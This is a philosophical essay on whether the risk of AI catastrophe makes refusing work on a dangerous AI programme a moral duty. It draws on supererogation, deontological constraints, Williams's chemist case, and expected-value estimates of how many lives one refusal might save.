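# Whether the threat of AI catastrophe makes heroic refusal a duty

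## The question and the ideas it rests on

Heroic refusal means declining to take part in dangerous work at great personal sacrifice, such as the loss of a career, liberty or life. Most people admire such refusals but do not think anyone has a duty to make them. Moral philosophers have argued since the late 1950s about whether this view is right, usually with examples in which a handful of lives depend on what one person does. Work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same issue at a much larger scale, because some of the people doing it believe it could kill everyone.

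Suppose a government recruits an engineer into its national AI programme. She has seen the plans, and she thinks the system may kill millions of people and might end humanity. If she refuses, she will lose her security clearance and with it her career, and she may be prosecuted. That is a greater sacrifice than Jacob Coxon made when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger two months before his equity would have vested, as Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios.

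People who hear that the engineer refused will probably admire her, but it is much less clear what they may say if she accepts. They might think that she passed up the chance to do something fine, or that she did wrong. Does the size of the danger turn a refusal we would admire into one we may demand?

### Urmson's soldier

An act is obligatory, or required, if it would be wrong not to do it, and permitted if it would not be wrong to do it. Everything obligatory is also permitted, but many permitted acts are not obligatory. For a long time moral philosophers classified actions as obligatory, forbidden, or merely permitted, meaning neither good nor bad to do. The philosopher J. O. Urmson argued in "Saints and Heroes" (1958) that theories with only these three categories were "totally inadequate to the facts of morality" (quoted in Brinkmann 2015, *Disjunctive duties and supererogatory sets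 of actions*).

Urmson's best-known case opens Dorsey's *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It* (2013). A squad of soldiers is practising with live grenades. One man drops a grenade, and it rolls near the others. Another soldier throws himself on it and dies shielding the rest. Urmson asks whether this soldier would have failed in his duty if he had stayed where he was, whether anyone could have told him afterwards, "You ought to have thrown yourself on that grenade", and whether a superior could decently have ordered him to do it. He answers each question with a clear no.

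The soldier's act is therefore not obligatory, but it is also clearly different from a merely permitted act, such as tying one's shoes with a double knot. Philosophers call acts like the soldier's supererogatory, from the Latin for paying out more than one owes. Such acts are morally good, better than something else the person could permissibly have done, and not required. Crisp (2022), in *Can you really do more than what duty requires?*, gives the example of someone who pledges 10 per cent of her income to charity, which seems to meet any plausible duty of giving. If she then moves to 50 per cent, people will praise her for going far beyond that duty.

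The exact definition of supererogatory acts matters for the engineer. One early formula described them as good to do but not bad not to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) explains that this formula is flawed because leaving a heroic act undone can have very bad results. If nobody covers the grenade, men die, and that is terrible even though none of them did wrong by ducking. The better formula is "good to do but not wrong not to do". Everyone can agree that the death of millions would be terrible without agreeing on whether the engineer would do wrong by joining the programme.

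Dorsey identifies another feature of many supererogatory acts, which is that they would be duties if they required little sacrifice from the agent. If the soldier could have smothered the grenade without hurting himself, he would have had a duty to do it. Similarly, in the philosopher John Rawls's account of heroism, a heroic act would normally be a duty if it involved no loss or risk to the agent. But if the agent's loss is the only reason the act isn't a duty, it is natural to ask whether that reason is still enough when much more is at stake. Suppose that the grenade were a bomb that would destroy a city. Urmson's questions would then be harder to answer. Some people will still answer no to all of them, but others will begin to hesitate, at least over whether anyone could say "you ought to have".

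The engineer's case differs from the soldier's in more than scale. The soldier can see the grenade and knows roughly what it will do, while the engineer has only an estimate of what the system might do. This uncertainty seems to weaken the case for a duty to refuse. But the government wants the engineer to help make the thing she fears, whereas the soldier did not make the grenade, and this seems to strengthen the case.

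Some philosophers reject the fourth box. In a 1982 paper that shares Urmson's title, *Saints and Heroes*, Pybus argued that no act goes beyond duty. Urmson had treated duty as the minimum people need to live together, which they can demand from one another like a debt. Pybus thought this set duty too low. She argued that anyone who sincerely praises the soldier in moral terms must think that people ought to be like him. She did not conclude that whole squads should pile onto grenades, since that would save nobody. Instead, she thought everyone ought to show as much courage as the soldier in facing whatever they find hard, and she suggested that an agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping is just as brave. On her view, the engineer apparently ought to show great courage, but this doesn't settle whether refusing was the right way to show it. Her argument is part of a wider puzzle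 about how the morally best act available can still be optional.

Urmson's supporters can accept another of Pybus's points, that most people think honesty is a duty but do not go around demanding it of their neighbours. So to say that we may "demand" the engineer's refusal means that she would act wrongly by accepting, but it does not imply that any particular person has the standing to lecture her.

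The refuser's own account cannot decide the matter either. People who have done heroic things often report that they only did what they had to do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supererogation notes. But if asked, they would probably say that they would not expect the same of everyone else in their place.

### Constraints, prerogatives and the demandingness objection

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, counting everyone equally. On this view, if you can save two strangers by giving up your life, you must. Consequentialists reject Urmson's fourth category, acts that are good but go beyond duty, because they hold that anything short of the best available act is wrong.

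Whether a consequentialist would tell the engineer to refuse depends on what her refusal would do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams, a critic of consequentialism, described George, a chemist with strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he turns it down, the job will go to a keener chemist who will push the work along faster. If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Very high stakes can therefore count in favour of joining, when someone careful would do more good inside the programme than outside it.

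The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes two objections to consequentialism. Critics say that it asks too much of people, and also that it permits too much, since it allows killing an innocent person whenever doing so would make the overall outcome even slightly better.

The usual answer to the complaint that consequentialism permits too much is to add constraints, which are prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Rawling's example in *Deontology* is that you may not intentionally kill an innocent person, even if that is the only way to stop other people from intentionally killing many more. Deontologists, the philosophers who believe in constraints, disagree about how firm they are. Some hold that constraints are absolute, as Roman Catholic moral theology traditionally does for the killing of the innocent,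 while others think they give way when nothing else will avert a catastrophe (McNaughton and Rawling 2011, *Deontological ethics*).

A constraint never requires anyone to seek out sacrifices, but keeping it can involve a great one. If the only way to save your life is to kill an innocent person, you have to accept your own death. The engineer's refusal looks more like ordinary decency under heavy pressure than like the soldier's leap if working on the programme would itself break a constraint.

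The demandingness objection to consequentialism is that a moral theory must be wrong if it demands too much of people. On a consequentialist view, it is wrong to spend an evening watching television if you could do more good at the food bank, and wrong to go to the food bank if you could do still more good delivering medicine abroad. The objection can also apply to deontological theories. W. D. Ross believed in duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he also held that you must otherwise produce the most good you can, so his theory demands nearly as much.

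Some philosophers accept that morality demands a great deal of us, and Peter Singer's drowning child argument is the best-known attempt to show that ordinary moral beliefs already commit us to this. Crisp similarly thinks that the idea of going beyond duty, together with the weight people give to their own interests, has kept duties of giving comfortably small for thousands of years, and that this has led to much preventable misery.

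Philosophers who find the objection convincing often answer it with a prerogative, a moral permission to do less than the best because of the sacrifice the best would require of you. If either you or two strangers must die, a prerogative allows you to save yourself. Samuel Scheffler, who gave the idea its standard form in 1982, suggested that people might give their own good somewhat more weight than other people's, perhaps up to ten times as much.

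The permission is personal. The engineer may appeal to her own losses, and perhaps to those of her children, but a stranger who could rescue either her or two other people has no such reason to choose her. The permission also doesn't require her to protect herself, so she remains free to refuse.

The objection that a duty is too demanding counts only the burden on the person who has the duty. The engineer's ruined career counts against requiring her to refuse, but the deaths that might follow if she joins do not count against letting her join. David Sobel argued in 2007 that this begs the question, because it assumes that harm a person causes matters more than harm a person merely allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands contains the reply that a duty not to kill is demanding when keeping it means letting yourself die. The loss in that case is one you merely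 allow, so the objection does not always rest on the assumption Sobel named. Someone thinking of millions of possible victims may still wonder why the objection leaves out their losses.

### Three possible answers

People who accept all of these terms can still disagree about the engineer. One view is that scale makes refusal a duty, because a personal loss that justifies standing back when ten lives are at stake no longer justifies it when ten million are. Consequentialists agree, provided that refusing would help, and so can many people who believe in prerogatives. If your own life counts for ten times a stranger's, you may keep it if ten strangers would die as a result, but not if eleven would. Some philosophers let the multiple rise with the size of the loss, so that you may weigh a headache at five times its impartial value and the loss of your legs or your life at twenty or thirty times.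 Any finite multiple is outweighed once enough lives are at stake.

The opposite answer is that scale never removes the option to decline. Some defenders of prerogatives argue that a person's body, time and labour are her own, and that if others could claim them whenever the total benefit was large enough, they would be no more hers than anyone else's. Libertarians go furthest and deny any duty to sacrifice one's own good for others, however small the sacrifice. A less extreme supporter of this answer can say that the engineer must help when doing so requires little sacrifice, but may decline when it requires as much as Urmson's soldier gave up, whether a squad or a continent is in danger. Constraints can still bind her on this view, so if taking the job amounts to killing, she has to turn it down.

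A middle answer is that scale matters up to a limit. When more lives are at stake, a person can be obliged to bear more, perhaps including the loss of a career. But there is a cost ceiling, a loss so great that no amount of good can make bearing it a duty. Death by torture is the usual candidate. Two people who accept this answer may still judge the engineer differently because they disagree about whether prison is above the ceiling.

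### The order of the judgement

Starting with the millions of deaths is a tempting mistake when judging a refusal like the engineer's. Any personal loss looks trivial beside that number, and the judge may never ask whether her refusal would prevent any of those deaths. Starting with her ruined life has the opposite effect.

The judge does better to start with the kind of duty that refusing would fulfil, which sometimes settles the case. If the programme's purpose is to kill civilians and her part in it would make her a killer, many deontologists would say that joining is wrong however much she would lose by refusing, and the judge can stop there without counting the people affected. George's objection to the weapons laboratory is partly of this kind, since he thinks that taking the job would be wrong, not just that he may turn it down.

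If no moral constraint settles the question, the case for a duty has to rest on the good that refusing would do, so the judge has to estimate how much one refusal would change. If an equally able engineer would take the job the next morning and the work would go on as before, the size of the danger gives the engineer who refuses little reason to ruin herself. If refusing would make some difference, it will often be a very small reduction in each person's risk, spread over a vast number of people. The judge then has to decide whether these small reductions add up to something that can outweigh one person's large and nearly certain loss.

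The judge can now ask how much extra weight the engineer may give to her own loss, because only at this point is there something definite to weigh it against. The next question is whether the stakes pass a threshold at which permission turns into duty. The judge can then ask whether the demand ever stops, since a person who has refused once may face the same choice the following year, or find that refusing is no longer enough and that she ought to speak out as well.

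The verdict comes last, and it need not be a plain yes or no. Someone who concludes that it would be wrong for the engineer to accept must still decide whether to blame her for it.

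## Identify the duty that refusal would fulfil

The government wants the engineer to build part of the system she fears. A colleague at her agency runs its weather forecasts, which endanger nobody, but he is well known from television, and if he resigned in protest, the scandal might delay the programme by a year. Both would lose their careers over the same possible catastrophe, but she would be refusing to endanger people herself, while he would be trying to protect people from a danger that others are creating.

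If the engineer's work would wrongfully endanger others, a moral constraint requires her to refuse it. The forecaster's resignation falls under the duty to help, which many deontologists think is limited. McNaughton and Rawling write that at some point, which is hard to locate, people have done all the good that duty requires and may decline to do more. A constraint can still apply when keeping it means losing one's life, so the loss of a career might excuse the forecaster for staying without excusing the engineer for joining.

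Courts have traditionally taken the same line about killing. Lyons quotes Lord Coleridge's judgment in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the English case of two shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy and ate him. Coleridge accepted that people generally have a duty to preserve their own lives, but said that "it may be the plainest and highest duty to sacrifice it". The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, is more lenient and allows some killings of innocent people that save more lives than they take. Under that rule the sailors might have had a defence, because one death kept several men alive. The engineer could not use this defence to protect her career, because it depends on how many lives the killing saves. Whether it could help her if joining the programme would itself save lives is part of the wider question of when great stakes override constraints.

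### Heroism in doing one's duty

On Urmson's view, refusing could be both the engineer's plain duty and heroic. He described a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city. As Archer explains in *Heroic Supererogation*, this doctor is only doing his duty, but he counts as a hero because fear or weakness of will would stop most people from doing theirs. Urmson also described a doctor who volunteers to go to a plague city, and Pybus reports that he thought this man went beyond his duty. The two doctors may run the same risk of infection and be equally brave, but the one who stays already has patients who depend on him, whereas nobody could have reproached the volunteer for remaining at home.

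Admiration for a refuser is therefore poor evidence that she was free to accept. As David Heyd notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supererogation, people often praise others for doing their duty, for instance when they overcome natural fear. It is more useful to ask, as Urmson did about the soldier, whether anyone could reasonably demand the act or blame the person for not doing it. Suppose the engineer takes the job, the system kills people, and a survivor asks how she could have built it. "Refusing would have ended my career" sounds like a weak answer. If the survivor asks the forecaster why he didn't resign, the same answer sounds much better.

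### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist offered a job at a weapons laboratory, separates the two duties almost completely. It appears in Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Several details make refusing harder. George cannot find other work, partly because of his poor health. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. The older chemist who offers to get him the post admits that he is alarmed by the zeal of the man who would otherwise fill it.

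Nearly all the consequences of George's refusal count against it. His family needs the salary, and the weapons will probably come sooner if he stays out. So he can't be refusing in order to protect the people the weapons might kill. If he has a duty to refuse, it must be a duty not to do that kind of work.

A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams believed this answer was wrong, and his argument appealed to George's integrity. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons, and Williams found it absurd to expect him to set that opposition aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results.

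Thomas Hurka reads the case differently in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands. He emphasizes George's belief that it is wrong for anyone to help develop immoral weapons, and that he, like everyone else, has a special duty to make sure he does not do so himself.

The two readings would lead someone judging the engineer's case to ask different questions. If George's refusal protects his deepest commitments, a chemist without those commitments could take the post with a clear conscience, so the judge should find out how much opposing the programme means to the engineer. On Hurka's reading, a colleague who has never thought about the matter would also do wrong by accepting, so the judge should look at the work and what it may do to people, and need not assess the engineer's character. Hurka's reading seems closer to what George believes, but that doesn't show that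 George is right, and his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Some people will suspect that George is squeamish about weapons and is letting his children suffer to spare his own feelings. Williams has a good reply. Someone who calls George squeamish is treating his reluctance as an unpleasant experience, and one man's unpleasant experience weighs little. But George's reluctance expresses the thought that accepting the job would be wrong, and calling him squeamish leaves open whether that thought is true. The engineer can give the same reply, though she still has to make her case about the system itself.

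### Telling the cases apart

George's story suggests asking whether there would still be an objection to taking part if refusing did no good at all, so that the programme continued at the same speed and nobody noticed. If the forecaster's resignation would achieve nothing, there is nothing wrong with his continuing to predict rain. There may still be an objection to the engineer's job, because that objection concerns what she would be doing, which can be wrong even if refusing is futile. If the objection disappears when refusing would do no good, the duty that refusal would fulfil is the duty to help.

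An objection that survives the test may still reflect only dislike of an employer, so the judge should ask whom the work would endanger and whether those people would have a legitimate complaint against the person who did it. Bus drivers and surgeons may kill people in the course of their work, but they do not normally wrong anyone by going to work, because they take care, the risk is low, and the people who bear it usually benefit from the service or have agreed to it. A programme that its own builders think might kill millions looks very different, since most of the people at risk have never heard of it and none of them has agreed to it. Its defenders can answer that the same people may gain a great deal, such as cures for diseases. This answer deserves consideration, but it would be easier to accept if the risk were closer to the one a bus driver imposes.

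George knows what his laboratory is for, but the engineer has only her estimate of the risk. If that estimate is badly wrong, her work may endanger people no more than the forecaster's does. She can use the test to identify which duty she would appeal to, but she needs evidence about the system before she can claim that the duty applies.

Working inside the programme does not settle whether someone has a duty to refuse. A specialist might be employed only to find faults that could make the system dangerous. If she does the job well and her presence doesn't speed up the rest of the work, she makes people safer. It is then hard to say whom she wrongs by staying, even though she has the same employer as the engineer. But if her reports mainly reassure officials who would otherwise have stopped the programme, her work adds to the danger, and a constraint may apply to her.

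### A small part in a shared danger

The hardest cases arise when the work is dangerous but each person's share of it is tiny. If a thousand engineers build a system, each may raise the chance of disaster by an amount too small to measure, and any of them can argue that her own part hurts nobody.

Climate ethicists have long argued about a similar excuse. In 2005 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considered someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He concluded that none of the moral principles he examined showed the drive to be wrong, given how little one car's emissions matter. He thought people should work on collective climate action instead. If he was right, an engineer might make the same argument about her few thousand lines of code.

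One reply is to multiply the small chance by the size of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one engineer's work raises the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, and the catastrophe would kill ten million people. Her work then causes ten deaths on average. A motorist who imposes a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person causes a millionth of a death on average, and we let people impose that risk just to drive to the beach. So the scale of the harm can make an ordinary-looking contribution wrongful. But the calculation assumes that small chances spread over many people can be added together, which some philosophers deny.

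Another reply is that it can be wrong to take part in a harmful undertaking even if one's own part makes no noticeable difference. Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in 1984. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the current through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any single torturer makes, but by the end all the victims are in agony. Most people think that each torturer nonetheless acts wrongly.

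Like Parfit's torturers, and unlike the Sunday drivers, the AI programme is an organised project that recruits people to supply its parts. But the torturers want their victims to suffer, while the engineers presumably hope that their system will kill nobody, which makes the comparison less damning. The idea that taking part is wrong may also be too broad, since it might apply to the cook in the staff canteen and perhaps to the taxpayers who fund the programme. We can reasonably treat the cook differently from the engineer, because the staff would need lunch wherever they worked, while the engineer's code is useful only in the dangerous system. Still, many jobs fall between these two, and there is no agreed point at which a contribution becomes too remote to count.

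Anyone judging the engineer's choice should be wary of carrying verdicts over from the climate debate. People who condemn the Sunday drive often rely on the fact that nothing important depends on it, so even a weak reason against it is enough. The engineer has a career at stake, and perhaps her liberty, so a weak reason against joining may not make joining wrong.

If the judge cannot tell whether someone's small contribution breaks a constraint, the judge can assume that it doesn't and ask whether the duty to help would require refusal anyway. Constraints normally demand more of people than the duty to help does, so if the duty to help requires refusal, the verdict is the same either way. If it doesn't, the judge will have to decide whether the contribution breaks a constraint.

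The size of the possible catastrophe therefore matters differently in the two kinds of case. For the engineer, it helps make the risk wrongful, and her duty to refuse then needs no special argument from catastrophe. A chemist whose employer tells him to hide test results showing that a drug will kill a dozen patients must refuse, even if he never works again. If the engineer's contribution would wrong people in the same way, her duty is at least as strong as his. The forecaster wrongs nobody by staying. He would have no duty to give up his career to prevent a few minor injuries, so only the number of people who might die could make resigning a duty.

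### Objections to a line between harming and not helping

Consequentialists reject this difference between the engineer and the forecaster. If only outcomes count, it does not matter in itself whether a person causes a death or fails to prevent it. Williams called this the doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that if I am responsible for anything, I am just as responsible for what I allow as for what I bring about. On this view, if the forecaster could delay the programme and chooses not to, he is responsible for whatever his silence allows.

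Williams attacked the doctrine with a second story. Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill them all. The villagers' relatives could then truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented it. But Williams insisted that Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. Treating Pedro as a mere effect of Jim's refusal ignores Pedro's own intentions. Similarly, a forecaster who keeps quiet does not make anyone build anything.

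Williams did not think that this settled what Jim should do, and he suspected that the utilitarian was probably right to tell Jim to shoot. He thought the distinction between action and inaction matters a great deal, but that it is unclear in ways that make it fail in very difficult cases, when people most need to rely on it. He preferred to distinguish between what a person does in pursuing their own projects and what others do in pursuing theirs. Even then he asked how far a person's objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed. This question raises a problem for anyone who thinks the engineer must refuse but the forecaster may carry on, because if the engineer's reason for refusing is that millions might die, the forecaster has the same reason.

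There is nevertheless a strong argument for keeping some such line between doing harm and allowing it, and people who want to leave the forecaster his choice have particular reason to accept it. Suppose you may save your own life rather than give it up for two strangers, and killing is no worse than letting die. Then you may kill two strangers to save yourself, which even consequentialists would not allow. Hurka concludes, as several critics of Scheffler's prerogative had argued, that a permission to put oneself first has to come with a stronger duty not to harm others. On this argument, if the forecaster may protect his career by staying silent, there must be a limit on what the engineer may do to protect hers.

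It is harder to explain why a person's own losses should count against the duty to help but not against a constraint, a question Shelly Kagan pressed in 1984. One answer is that they count against both, but constraints are much stronger. In Hurka's invented example, you may intentionally kill an innocent person only if doing so saves at least 100 others, and your permission to save your own life is as strong as a duty to save ten strangers. Your own survival can then never justify the killing by itself, but it can make the difference in a close case, so saving 90 people might be enough if you were one of them. If a life carries so little weight here, a career would carry even less. Other philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, think that one's own losses count for nothing against a duty not to kill.

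Some take an intermediate position, which could help the engineer more than George. They think that if a runaway trolley is about to kill you, you may divert it onto a track where it will kill a bystander, but you may not stop it by throwing an innocent person in front of it. In the first case you foresee the bystander's death but don't use it, while in the second you kill someone as a means of saving yourself. The engineer is closer to the person who diverts the trolley, because any deaths would be an unwanted result of her work, whereas George would be helping to make things whose purpose is to kill. But Hurka wonders why one's own good should weigh against some duties not to harm but not others.

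Even if that question has an answer, the trolley case justifies less than the engineer needs. The person on the track saves a life at the expense of one other person, whereas the engineer would save a career at the possible expense of millions. Her best remaining argument is that she would add only a very small risk, while the person who diverts the trolley is certain to kill. To assess that argument, the judge needs some idea of how much difference she would make.

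## Estimate how much one refusal would change

The engineer fears a system that might kill everyone, but the programme will probably go on if she turns the job down. The stakes of her refusal are only the part of the danger it would remove, which may be small even when the danger is enormous.

A rough estimate needs the number of people at risk, the probability of catastrophe, and the fraction of that probability that her refusal would remove. Multiplying them gives the lives that refusing would save on average:

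expected lives saved = people at risk × probability of catastrophe × fraction of that probability removed

Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that its probability is 10 per cent, and that her refusal removes one millionth of that probability. Without her refusal there are 800 million expected deaths, and refusing reduces that number by 800. The probability falls from 10 per cent to 9.99999 per cent, so her refusal has about one chance in ten million of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Each person's own risk falls by the same one in ten million, and the total of 800 assumes that such small reductions can be added across people.

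It also assumes that nobody replaces her. If the programme hires someone who does 95 per cent of the work she would have done, her refusal removes only the other 5 per cent, and the 800 expected lives fall to 40.

Changing any of the inputs by a factor of ten changes the answer by a factor of ten:

| Change to one input | Expected lives if nobody replaces her | Expected lives if a replacement does 95 per cent of the work |
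|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 40 |
| 800 million people at risk, not 8 billion | 80 | 4 |
| Probability of 1 per cent, not 10 | 80 | 4 |
| Refusal removes a ten-millionth, not a millionth | 80 | 4 |
| Refusal removes a hundred-thousandth, not a millionth | 8,000 | 400 |

The replacement's share is easy to get wrong, and a small error in it can change the result a lot. Raising it from 95 to 99.5 per cent cuts the 40 lives to 4, because a tenth as much work is left undone. Errors in different estimates also multiply, so if the probability and the fraction are both ten times too high, the 800 lives should be 8.

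If the whole world is in danger, the number of people cannot be far wrong, and even someone who is certain of catastrophe gets only ten times the figures in the top row. But the fraction could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so it deserves most of the judge's attention.

### Where the 10 per cent comes from

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote, in response to Coxon's resignation, that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that the more senior an AI developer's employees are, the more they worry.

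Researchers gave similar estimates before the present systems existed. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. AI was much weaker then, so these answers are now mainly of historical interest.

Hubinger's figure is an informed guess, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. People who choose to work on AI safety were probably more worried than most to begin with. But they also know the systems well, and their employer profits from building them, which gives them some reason to play the danger down.

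His estimate covers AI from every developer. If the engineer's programme accounts for a fifth of the danger, closing it altogether would remove about 2 of the 10 percentage points, and her refusal alone would remove a tiny part of those 2.

### How much time a refusal buys

It is very hard to estimate directly what fraction of a worldwide risk one person could remove. It is easier to estimate how long her refusal would delay the dangerous system, and then what the extra time would be worth.

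A recent decision by a whole company gives some sense of scale. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved the model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November 2026 to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put this delay into its model of AI progress and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is this small because the company's other research and development continues.

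Recurring delays postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by more than a single delay does. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study a rule requiring companies to wait before using each new AI model in their own AI research. In that model, a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. A vacancy that the programme fills within a month is like Anthropic's single delay, but the permanent loss of a rare specialist is more like the waiting period, since it may slow every later system too.

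Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. He gave no figure in the passage that Gould and Bostock quote. If, for illustration, two years would halve the risk and every day counts equally, Anthropic's two or three days would remove about one part in 600 of the risk, or some 1.4 million expected lives on the numbers above. For the engineer to remove a millionth of the risk, her refusal would have to postpone dangerous capabilities by about two minutes. If delays shrink as much as Anthropic's did, she would have to hold up a training run of that kind by roughly half an hour.

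A leading specialist might well do that by staying away, but one of several hundred competent programmers might not. The estimate also depends heavily on how long a slowdown must last to reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If halving it took ten years, the same two minutes would be worth 160 expected lives instead of 800. Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it to make the systems safer, and it is hard to believe anyone would use two minutes that way.

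A refusal can have an effect through publicity as well as lost labour. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, and Anthropic may be able to manage without him. But within days of his resignation, two senior colleagues publicly confirmed some of what he had said, which had not usually happened when others resigned with similar warnings. The engineer may not have that opportunity, because someone who leaves a secret government programme is often not free to explain why.

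### Whether someone else would do the work

Refusing a dangerous job usually makes some difference, though people who stay in such jobs often say that someone else would do the same work just as fast. The government's recruiters presumably approached the engineer because they preferred her to the next candidate, and the post may stay vacant for months while that candidate gets a security clearance. The effect also depends on where the replacement comes from. If he leaves another dangerous AI programme, her refusal slows that programme instead, but if he would otherwise have been designing bridges, it slows only work on bridges. The judge can look at how long similar posts have stayed vacant and whether earlier departures changed the schedule.

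Refusing would save 40 lives, so 40 is the right figure for assessing the duty to help. The figure of 800 is closer to the danger she would create by doing the work herself, which is what matters for a constraint against endangering others.

### Refusing together

The replacement argument weakens when many people refuse at once, because good replacements run out. Suppose a thousand engineers refuse, each of whom would have contributed as much to the danger as ours. If replacements do 95 per cent of their work, the refusals save 40,000 expected lives, or 40 each. But the programme will struggle to find a thousand people who are nearly as good. If the replacements do only half the work, the refusals save 400,000 expected lives, or 400 each.

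The engineer can't simply take 400 as the effect of her refusal, since that effect depends on what the others do. If 999 colleagues are refusing anyway, her refusal may have an even larger effect, because replacements are already scarce. If nobody else refuses, the figure is 40 again. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) cites an argument of this type that Allen Buchanan made about revolutions in 1979. Each worker may have much to gain from a revolution and still have no self-interested reason to join it, because one person's chance of making it succeed is negligible. If every engineer reasons this way, nobody refuses and the programme keeps all its staff.

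To escape the problem, people need some assurance that others will act too. In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported on the letter that month in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, and by September it had more than 1,300 signatures. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. An engineer who knows that hundreds of colleagues share her worry has more reason to hope she would not refuse alone.

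Signing the letter did not commit anyone to stop work, however, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also signed it, so employees who signed were hardly defying him. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want a coordinated slowdown, but weak evidence that they would walk out to get one.

### When refusing makes things worse

The fraction can also be negative. If the engineer is unusually careful, and her replacement would add a fifth more to the danger than she would, her refusal adds 160 expected deaths. George's refusal would have had the same drawback.

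AI companies make this argument about themselves. Marks wrote that developers keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, and Coxon said that Anthropic's staff believe no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Anyone who accepts this will think refusing to work for the most careful company makes everyone less safe. The same reasoning appeals to governments, and Amodei has argued against a pause, saying that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

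Lifland and his colleagues disagree with him. They want an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiations on an international slowdown. If the talks failed, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. On this view, refusals that slow a national programme could reduce the danger, but much depends on how other governments respond.

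The argument for staying in deserves some suspicion, because almost anyone can use it. Several competing companies cannot all be the most responsible one, and the people who make the argument are usually paid by the company they favour. The engineer should be able to name something she would do differently from her replacement, such as insisting on a particular test, and have some reason to think her superiors would listen. Otherwise, the judge should not assume that her presence makes the programme safer. Even if it does, a moral constraint may still forbid the work.

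The judge will often be unsure whether a refusal helps or harms, and the estimate should include both possibilities. If there is a 60 per cent chance that refusing saves 800 expected lives and a 40 per cent chance that it causes 800 expected deaths, refusing saves an expected 160 lives on balance.

### Tiny chances of saving everyone

Even the larger figure of 800 lives is based on a one-in-ten-million chance that refusing makes any difference. If a replacement would do most of the same work, the chance is one in two hundred million. It may seem foolish to ruin a career for so small a chance, however large the expected number of lives saved.

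The case for multiplying the chance of success by the number of lives saved is easiest to see with less extreme numbers. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The riskier charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people on average, so a donor might understandably choose it. Unfortunately, the same reasoning implies that donors should let someone die for a one in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people.

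Stopping somewhere in between is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for 100 years at slightly worse odds, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1 per cent. Every swap looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

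Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous payoffs must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, giving up any certain good for a minute chance of a big enough prize. It may be timid, sometimes turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

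Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who always go by expected value will sometimes end up poor and close to death for no good reason. If one in ten million counts as very small, then under his rule, the engineer's refusal is pointless.

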